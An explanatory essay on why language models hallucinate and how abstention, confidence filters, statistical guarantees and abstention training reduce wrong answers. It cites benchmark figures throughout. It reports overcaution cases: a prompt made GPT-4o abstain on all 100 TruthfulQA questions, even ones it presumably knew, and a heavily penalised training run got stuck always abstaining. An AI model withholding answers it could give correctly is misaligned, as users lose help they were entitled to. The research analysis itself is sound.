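The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list all the models in a given set, at every stage of training, and all possible inputs. They then construct a ground truth that differs from the first model's answer on the first input, from the second model's answer on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one input. A variation makes each model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

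Finally, they argue that this formal world is part of the real one, so real language models must hallucinate as well.

The mathematics is sound, but the third premise counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth gives some other answer. If abstaining doesn't count as a falsehood, the conclusion no longer follows. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model can decline any number of questions before it answers one. But they maintain that any model that answers some questions outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world."

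That is true, but Xu and colleagues construct that world to contradict the model. The exam program answers questions about scores it has never seen, so it would make mistakes in a world where a score of 0.9 fails and 0.7 passes, but a fixed pass mark rules out such a world. The disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise. A never-wrong learner needs some assurance about which rules are possible, and they allow it none. Such an assurance is reasonable for a pass mark, but nobody knows how to give one for everything people ask a chatbot.

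A system can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still rarely be wrong. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that such errors are inevitable but deny that their inevitability explains language models' problems in practice.

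Xu and colleagues also give concrete tasks that some models can't do. For example, every language model in use runs in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of its input. Listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes exponential time, so the models must fail once *n* is large enough. However, a model that can't produce the list could output a message that the task is too long instead of a wrong list.

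They also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult a database or other outside source, because such models get information about the ground truth beyond the training examples. They consider outside sources a potentially effective remedy but say that using them on a large scale is still an open problem.

### Why models that predict text well make false statements

Another argument that language models will hallucinate is based on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that a model that does this well will state falsehoods even if every document it learned from is true.

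They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where. They assume that false combinations vastly outnumber true ones and that the training data don't indicate which unseen combinations are true. They also assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that it produces each kind of statement about as often as it appears in real text.

Suppose 20% of the statements of this kind in new text are about facts missing from the training data. About 20% of a calibrated model's statements of this kind will then also be about such facts. The model can't distinguish true statements about these facts from false ones, and nearly all the possible statements are false, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

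The share of false statements is therefore at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and some corrections. For a bound that holds with 99% probability, one correction is 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. This correction is negligible for lunches, but a birthday has only 364 possible wrong dates, so the correction is about 82 percentage points and the bound is useless for birthdays.

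Kalai and Vempala say their result does not make hallucination inevitable. It doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules, or facts that appear many times in the training data. Their analysis also leaves out prompts and the option to say "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the argument to prompts and abstentions and to many other kinds of error. They compare producing text with an apparently easier task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training source, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem, in its version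 without prompts, is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misclassification. If the model gives a false text a probability above 1/|E|, the test classifies that text as valid. Each false text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces that text more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

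The model can also give valid texts too little probability. If it is calibrated, texts below the threshold make up the same share of its output as of the training source. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be false.

In the birthday example, the model can't judge dates for the 20% of questions about people it hasn't seen, so it misclassifies half of those test items, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling that gives 20%. Each question has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the correction |V|/|E| subtracts about 0.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 19.5% of its answers wrong.

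That calculation assumes the 20% is known exactly. The full theorem for arbitrary facts also allows for sampling error. With a million training examples, this correction is about 12 points, which reduces the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A calibrated model would learn to produce the phrase as often as it appears in the text, which has little to do with which facts the model has learned. For example, people who write obituaries know the dates they give, so a model that imitates obituaries will give dates too, even when it hasn't learned the right ones.

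Kalai and colleagues say that later experiments largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen only once in the training data. But the bound doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may just be worse than databases at storing titles.

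A trigram model, an older type of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of". If both prompts are equally common and it has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

### Why a system that never errs must be miscalibrated

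OpenAI's 2025 paper, an earlier version of the same work, disputes the claim by Xu and colleagues and others that hallucinations are inevitable. It argues that this is true only of base models, which have been through pretraining alone. The theorem allows an error rate of zero if δ is large enough, as it is for the system with a database and a calculator.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple calibrated learner that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for anyone else, in cases where the text would give a date. Its error rate is close to 20%. If it said "I don't know" instead of picking a date, its error rate would fall to zero. But in real text, 20% of the statements give a birthday for someone whose birthday the learner hasn't seen, and it would never produce such a statement. δ would therefore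 rise from 0 to 20 points, exactly enough to reduce the lower bound on errors to zero.

This is miscalibration in an unusual sense, a mismatch between how often the system gives a reply and how often that reply occurs in real text. The memorising system is completely certain of every date it gives and is always right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. A useful assistant doesn't need to reproduce the frequencies of real text, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that models trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

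Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, though. If the model could predict its training text better by raising or lowering all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor, training would tend to make that change. δ is zero when no such change helps. A developer who wants a model that abstains therefore has to change it after pretraining or add something outside it.

Some evidence suggests that later training has this effect. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after later reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Kalai and Vempala note that GPT-4 also hallucinated less, but that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind in their theorem. So the GPT-4 result is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it directly.

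None of this explains how to make a model abstain at the right moments. For birthdays, the system only has to check whether it has memorised the date, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of facts to check. Much of what it answers correctly doesn't appear word for word in its training data, so it would lose many correct answers if it abstained on everything unseen.

### Accurate text that leaves things out

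When a model writes freely, it can avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off between validity and breadth, the variety of valid text a model can produce. According to the summary of their results in OpenAI's 2025 paper, for broad classes of languages (sets of valid strings), any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text.

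Suppose a program sees 4, 8, 16 and 32 and has to produce more members of the same set, which could be the powers of two, the multiples of four or the even numbers. It can safely produce 64, which belongs to all three sets, but not 12, which isn't a power of two. If the program produces only safe numbers and the set is really the even numbers, it will always be right but will leave out most of the set.

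Seeing a 6 would settle the question, since only the even numbers include it. But for broad enough collections of possible sets, more examples don't remove the trade-off.

Avoiding errors by omitting facts can be harder to notice than abstention. A user who reads "I don't know" can look for the answer elsewhere, but one who asks for a biography and gets three accurate paragraphs may not realise that the model left out ten years of the person's life.

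## Withholding answers below a confidence threshold

A developer can estimate how likely each of a general-purpose model's answers is to be right, even though the model has no list of the facts it has learned. The model still answers every question, but a separate step replaces the answer with "I don't know" when the estimate is below a confidence threshold.

The best threshold depends on the error penalty L. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right. Giving it earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses L points with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected score is *p* − L(1 − *p*). Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore better when *p* is greater than L(1 − *p*), which rearranges to:

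*p* > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character-recognition programs in the 1950s. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (L = 1), the system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and to 90% when L is 9.

This is why the exam program's abstentions were worthwhile only if L was above 3, since a guess in the gap around the pass mark was right about three times in four. For any finite L, t stays below 1. Requiring that a system never be wrong means setting an infinite penalty, so the system can answer only when it is certain.

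Kalai and colleagues point out that an examiner can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention, with 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They find this scheme easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit, it makes sense to guess only when an answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Chow's rule requires the true value of *p*, but in practice the system has only an estimate. The estimate may rank answers badly, giving some wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. It may also rank them well but be too high or too low, for example by giving 90% to answers that are right 60% of the time.

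### Reading a risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts a model's answers from most to least confident, then calculates coverage and selective risk at each point down the list. A perfect ranking would keep the risk at zero until the right answers ran out, while a useless one would produce a roughly flat curve at the model's overall error rate. The area under the curve reflects both the quality of the ranking and the model's accuracy, and lower is better.

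*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* reported several points on such curves for image classifiers in 2017. The table shows how many test images each classifier could label while keeping the selective risk below a given limit. CIFAR-10 has ten image categories, CIFAR-100 has a hundred and ImageNet has a thousand.

| Ceiling on selective risk | Coverage, CIFAR-10 | Coverage, CIFAR-100 | Coverage, ImageNet |
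|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | 100% | 78% | 87% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier labeled about 93.5% of all images correctly, so it could answer every one and keep its error rate under 10%. On ImageNet, lowering the maximum error rate from 20% to 2% reduced coverage, the share of images the classifier answered, by 61 percentage points.

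Zhang and colleagues give similar figures for language models, in a study that mainly compares filters with models trained to abstain. They applied one filter to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to answer without looking anything up. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, 19% of its answers were wrong at 78% coverage, 9% at 60% coverage and 3% at 46% coverage. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, 39% were wrong at 47% coverage, and 18% were still wrong at 17% coverage. The same model and filter can therefore be fairly reliable on one kind of question and poor on another.

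Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the selective risk, because some wrong answers may be among the most confident. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. At a threshold of 85%, one filter on Qwen3-14B released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, and both were right. On a set drawn from Natural Questions, it released one of 500 answers, which was marked wrong.

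### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. The simplest estimate of confidence multiplies these probabilities, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 95%, an answer of ten tokens gets about 60% and one of fifty tokens gets about 8%, even if both are true. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but the result still reflects how predictable the wording is as well as whether the claim is true. For example, a model may split the probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which lowers the score of each even though both name the same city.

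Another approach is to ask the model to check itself. A method called P(True) gives the model the question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word. The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but Terven and colleagues cite earlier findings that such statements are often overconfident.

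Agreement between samples is a third source of evidence. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answers can differ when the program repeats a question. They tend to agree if the model has learned the fact and to vary if it is guessing. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) took one main answer and ten further samples from Google's Gemini Pro, and counted how many samples matched the main answer. The model itself judged the matches. Its prompt included the question, because whether two answers agree can depend on what the user asked. For example, "London" and "Paris" are equally good replies to a request for any European capital. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups.

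Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over ten wrong answers. Two samples will both be right 36% of the time and will agree on a wrong answer only 1.6% of the time. If the system answers only when they agree, about 4% of its answers will be wrong, compared with 40% without the check. But if the model always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong, two samples will agree on that answer 16% of the time, and about 31% of the answers given will be wrong. Taking more samples won't reveal an error that the model repeats every time, such as a popular myth it has learned.

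Finally, a developer can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it answers and predicts whether the answer is right. To train it, the developer needs answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds very little computation, whereas measuring agreement requires the model to answer each question many times.

The choice of confidence measure makes a large difference. Across nine combinations of model and question set, Zhang and colleagues found that an average of 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, so about four in ten were correct. With semantic entropy, the average was 85% at the same coverage. Probes on the unmodified models did about as well as semantic entropy, with average selective risks within about 1.5 points of each other.

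Training can also improve self-evaluation. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict which were correct. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for random scores. On TriviaQA, this rose from 78% with ordinary P(True) to 85% with the trained copy. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, ordinary P(True) released 20% of the answers, of which 23% were wrong, while the trained copy released 31%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Changing the threshold alone could not have both increased coverage and reduced selective risk.

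Correcting the confidence scores without changing how they rank the answers is much easier. Terven and colleagues used 500 TriviaQA questions with known answers to fit a curve that converted the model's raw P(True) scores into realistic probabilities. With the raw scores, the filter released 71% of the answers on the test questions, and 36% of those were wrong, so it scored worse than always abstaining. After the correction, it released 20% of the answers, of which 23% were wrong, and scored slightly better than always abstaining. The raw scores had been too high, so too many answers had passed the threshold.

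### What a statistical guarantee promises

Even a corrected confidence estimate can be off by an unknown amount, so two methods use it only to rank answers, not as a probability. They set the threshold by counting errors on a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that the developer kept out of training.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* calls its method selection with guaranteed risk. The developer chooses a ceiling on selective risk, such as 2%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 0.1%. The algorithm then does the following:

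1. It sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the examples above the threshold and calculates how high the true selective risk could plausibly be, given that count.
3. If this upper bound is under the ceiling, it tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one.
4. It repeats this, halving the range each time, and returns the final threshold with its upper bound.

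The algorithm tries several thresholds, so it divides the permitted 0.1% chance of failure among them. With 5,000 calibration examples, it has 13 steps. If 1,000 examples lie above a threshold and all of them are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 0.9%, because a classifier with that error rate would occasionally get 1,000 in a row right. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 9,500 answers without an error. The method can guarantee a low risk but not zero risk, because the bound stays above zero however many examples are right.

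In each of the 2017 tests, the error rate on new images stayed below the calculated bound. For example, an ImageNet classifier answered for 59% of the images, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 2% on those answers. It could name five categories per image, and an answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that raising the threshold can increase selective risk, so the halving search may fail to find a threshold that meets the ceiling. The algorithm's upper bound is still valid in that case, but it may be higher than the developer asked for.

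Their own method, conformal abstention, limits the error rate over all questions instead. This can only fall as the threshold rises, since withholding an answer never creates an error. With *n* calibration questions and a target error rate α, the method picks the lowest threshold for which:

(errors on the calibration set + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the method allows up to 49 errors. It counts the user's next question as one more error, which makes at most 50 among 1,000 questions. If the user's question is as likely as any of the others to be one of those 50, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 5%.

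That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give a threshold that is too low. A developer who wants the limit to hold for 95% of calibration sets needs a wider safety margin. With 999 questions, the simplest formula adds a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, which would reduce the permitted errors from 49 to 11. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested several tighter formulas and report that the method kept errors within the target on their question sets. When answers were long, the method abstained less often if it measured confidence by agreement between samples rather than by token probabilities.

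A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong would meet the 5% target, but its answers would be no more likely to be right than wrong. A limit on selective risk is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, though it is harder to guarantee.

Neither guarantee applies to any particular answer. Suppose 90% of a system's answers concern famous people and 1% of those are wrong, while 10% concern obscure people and 11% of those are wrong. Its overall selective risk is 2%. A user who asks only about obscure people would see an error rate of 11%, more than five times the overall rate, although the guarantee would still be true.

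### When the guarantee fails

Both methods assume that users' questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. If they don't, the error counts may no longer be reliable. Terven and colleagues tested this by correcting their confidence scores on TriviaQA, then using the same correction and thresholds on Natural Questions. They did not claim a formal guarantee, but a well-calibrated filter should have a selective risk of at most 35% at a threshold of 65%, and at most 15% at a threshold of 85%.

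| Filter and threshold | Highest expected risk | Selective risk, TriviaQA | Selective risk, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), 65% | 35% | 23% | 63% |
| Trained filter, 65% | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| Trained filter, 85% | 15% | 11% | 34% |

All three filters stayed within the expected limit on TriviaQA but exceeded it on Natural Questions, where each scored worse than a program that always abstains.

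Some of these apparent errors came from the grader, which accepted only answers that matched a listed one exactly, apart from details such as capitals. A partial review of 75 responses from each question set, done with the help of ChatGPT and one human annotator, found that 19 of the Natural Questions responses marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the trained filter's score was still slightly below zero, but the margin of error included zero, so the filter may be about as good as always abstaining on the new questions.

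Grading errors also matter for formal guarantees, because a guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues graded 100 answers by hand from one dataset with long answers and found that a standard word-overlap measure had misgraded 45 of them. They switched to a similarity score from the language model, which made 4 mistakes. They still estimate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so a measured limit of 5% could mean a real error rate of 10%.

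A guarantee also stops holding when the developer changes the model. Zhang and colleagues further trained three models to answer more accurately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the training often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Probes did better because the researchers fitted new ones to the trained model. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks would have to repeat the calibration each time, using questions like those its users currently ask.

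A bad confidence estimate, by contrast, lowers coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. If the scores were random numbers, conformal abstention would still keep the error rate under its target, but it would have to withhold most answers.

### Two samples on SimpleQA

In a 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple agreement check on four large models (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5), using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then received the question and both answers and judged whether the answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and "I don't know" otherwise. The method had no threshold to tune and used no calibration set.

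The results without the check are averages over the same two answers, so the comparison does not depend on one lucky or unlucky sample. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. The whole experiment was run in February 2026, and its queries cost $2,778.56.

The article gives scores at different error penalties (L). At L = 0, the score is the accuracy. At L = 1, it is the accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting the second score from the first gives the error rate. The table shows the results calculated this way, first without the check and then with it. Because the published scores are rounded, each figure could be off by about a point, or slightly more for selective risk.

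| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from the first three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions. It worked much better than withholding the same number of answers at random, which would have left about 20% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies wrong instead of 9%. With GPT-5, the check withheld about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions.

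None of the four came close to eliminating wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, still answered about one question in eleven incorrectly, usually after producing two consistent answers. SimpleQA's few defective questions could explain only some of these cases, so most must be real errors that a second sample did not expose.

Accuracy fell in all four models, so a developer who judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. With L = 0, where the instructions were always to guess, the second step picked the better of the two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points. With L = 1, stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 out of 100 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Adding the check raised them further, to 30 and 26.

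At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero with the rule in the prompt but without the check, so always abstaining would have scored better. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions told it to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, but they still did not abstain enough.

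The check helped at these penalties too, but often not enough to bring a score above zero. The figures in the table come from prompts that did not mention the scoring. If they are scored at L = 3, then with the check Gemini 3 Pro gets about 34 and GPT-5 about 0, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 remain below zero. At L = 9, all four are below zero.

Kalai and colleagues also tested OpenAI's small models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA without the check. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini again guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. When the prompt told both to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 22% right, against 20% for o4-mini. The two models have about the same knowledge, at least by this test, so GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate comes mainly from abstaining.

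With the extra guesses, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred, and its totals rose by about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the new guesses were right. By Chow's rule, they were worth making only if the penalty for a wrong answer was less than about a tenth of the reward for a right one. GPT-5-mini had therefore been right to withhold most of them, and it did so without an outside filter.

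## Language models trained to say "I don't know"

GPT-5-mini produces "I don't know" the same way it produces any other reply, so it needs no outside filter to abstain. A developer can get this behaviour by prompting for it or by training the model further after pretraining.

### Asking a model to abstain

Instructing a model to abstain takes almost no effort, and it works well when the model only has to detect that a text lacks the answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten came with a text that contained the answer. The other 40 came with contradictory sources, a text that lacked the answer, or no text, so the models should have abstained.

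Without an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o answered 15 of those 40 questions. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it answered none of them, but it also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often such an instruction causes needless abstention.

In a second test, Hintsanen used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, and supplied no text with them. With the instruction, GPT-4o abstained on all 100. Hintsanen scored this as perfect because any answer, even a true one, counted as a hallucination. But GPT-4o presumably knew some of the answers, and the instruction stopped it from giving them.

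Instructions have worked less well when a model has to judge its own knowledge. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Under the scoring rules stated in the prompts, a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

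On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models got 85% to 96% right and almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they got 6% to 36% wrong and never abstained in about 70,000 replies. With a penalty of 25, even the best model would have scored higher by always abstaining.

The warnings had more effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of these with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek-V3 went from 2% to 11%. The models could therefore abstain, but mostly did so when the questions were very hard.

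Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Their example is a reply from DeepSeek-V3 to a question about two salaries. The reply includes a note that the question is ambiguous and a draft answer of "I don't know", but it then gives a total of $99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. However, that total is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, so the question or its answer key may be at fault. The conclusion is also too strong for newer models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough.

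### Training on the questions a model gets wrong

The most direct way to train a model to abstain starts with finding out what it doesn't know. The developer asks it a large set of questions, grades the answers, and writes new training examples in which "I don't know" replaces each wrong answer. The developer then trains the model to imitate these examples, a process called supervised fine-tuning.

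R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to say whether it is sure of its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, every training example contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly before this training and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. When the trained model says it is unsure, the system counts that as an abstention.

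The labels describe the model as it was when the developer tested it. If later training teaches it new facts, some of the "unsure" labels will be out of date, and the developer has to repeat the test.

R-Tuning did poorly in the 2026 comparison. Qwen3-8B trained with R-Tuning answered 60% of the TriviaQA questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong. The original model with a semantic-entropy filter answered the same share of questions, and only 9% of its answers were wrong. One possible reason is that R-Tuning also trains the model to write out answers it couldn't give before, which is close to training it to guess.

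In the Hasso Plattner Institute interview *What if AI admitted its weaknesses?*, Roi Cohen and Konstantin Dobler, two doctoral students in Germany, describe adding an "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary. They run a pretrained model on ordinary text and check which tokens it predicts wrongly. They then train the model to keep its correct predictions and produce the new token in place of the incorrect ones. Any text works, so nobody has to write or grade questions.

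A wrong prediction doesn't always show a lack of knowledge, though. If the text reads "Paris is a beautiful city" and the model predicts "large" instead of "beautiful", it makes no factual error. Cohen and Dobler acknowledge that there can be several correct answers and that creative writing has no defined right or wrong. A commercial chatbot would have to handle all these cases, and they give this as one reason why models trained to say "I don't know" aren't already widespread.

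### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely. TruthRL, a method that Zhepei Wei, Xiao Yang and colleagues published in 2026, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If the model gives four wrong answers and one "I don't know" to a question, the average score is −0.8. The abstention scores 0.8 above that average, so training makes it more likely. If the model gives four right answers and one abstention, the average is 0.8 and training makes the abstention less likely. Training for accuracy alone would give wrong answers and abstentions the same score, so the first case would not make the model more likely to abstain.

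Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation. It replaces the −1 with the error penalty L, which the developer chooses. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle reports what five to seven inhabitants say, and the model has to work out who is a knight. The table shows approximate results on new puzzles, some calculated from the paper's scores at different penalties.

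| L during training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 77.5% | at most 3% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.2% | 40% |
| 20 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

Training with L = 5 produced 18 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong answers per hundred puzzles than training with no penalty. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one.

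With a penalty of L = 20, training failed because the model got stuck always abstaining. This was far from the best policy, since the copy trained with L = 10 would have scored about 56 out of 100 under the L = 20 penalty. The L = 10 copy almost got stuck too. About a quarter of the way through training, it was abstaining on at least 90% of the easy puzzles, but this rate later fell to about 10%.

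By the end of training, the L = 10 copy still abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles. It may have learned only to recognise a type of puzzle that it rarely finishes. Hard puzzles are easy to recognise because their statements contain nested phrases such as "if and only if", and before training about 90% of the model's attempts at them exceeded its length limit. Recognising such puzzles would not help it tell whether it has the right birthday for someone.

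Some of the abstentions were also unnecessary. Mohamadi and colleagues let the L = 1 copy try again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all. This raised the share of puzzles it got right from 77.5% to 92.5%, with fewer than 8% wrong. About four in five of the additional answers were right, well above the 50% needed at L = 1.

### Knowing more or saying less

A trained model can have a lower selective risk than the original because it chooses better when to abstain or because it has become better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing a trained model with a filter on the original model at the same coverage, *c*. If *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, then:

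selective risk = *r*₀/*c* − A − D × (1 − *c*)/*c*

A, answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. D, distinguishing ability, is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, gets about 398 of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions wrong if it answers them all. After TruthRL training, it abstains on 273 questions, 235 of which the original model would have got wrong. That leaves 163 errors. Training also corrected 45 more answers than it made wrong, leaving 118 errors in 727 answers, or 16%.

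A semantic-entropy filter on the original model, also set to withhold 273 answers, caught 237 wrong ones, slightly more than TruthRL did. But the filter can't correct answers, so 161 errors remained and the selective risk was 22%. TruthRL's whole advantage in this case came from giving better answers.

The pattern held on average across three models and three sets of questions. Of the answers the filter withheld, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. TruthRL's better answers lowered its selective risk by about 5 percentage points.

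TruthRL therefore teaches a model to abstain selectively. In the TriviaQA example, 86% of the questions Qwen2.5-7B left unanswered were ones it would otherwise have got wrong, compared with about 40% if it had abstained at random. But a filter could extract equally good information about when to abstain from the untrained model, so there is little sign that training made the model better at identifying questions it would get wrong.

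Both methods also lose some correct answers. In the example, the original model would have correctly answered 38 of the 273 questions that TruthRL left unanswered. Those 38 are about 6% of the original model's correct answers.

If most of TruthRL's benefit comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with a probe as the filter. The table compares it with three ways of training a model to abstain. The third, UCPO (Xianzhou Zeng and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. Each row shows average selective risk at the coverage of that row's abstention-trained model, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

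| Abstention training | Average coverage | Selective risk | Original model with semantic-entropy filter | Accuracy training with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no extra training. Accuracy training with a probe beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, it led by only 1.5 points on average and did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons.

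That small lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. On that model, accuracy training with a probe had an average selective risk 5 points lower than TruthRL's, but on the other two models its risk was 0.3 points higher. The evidence therefore supports the view that abstention training is unnecessary more strongly than the view that it is inferior.

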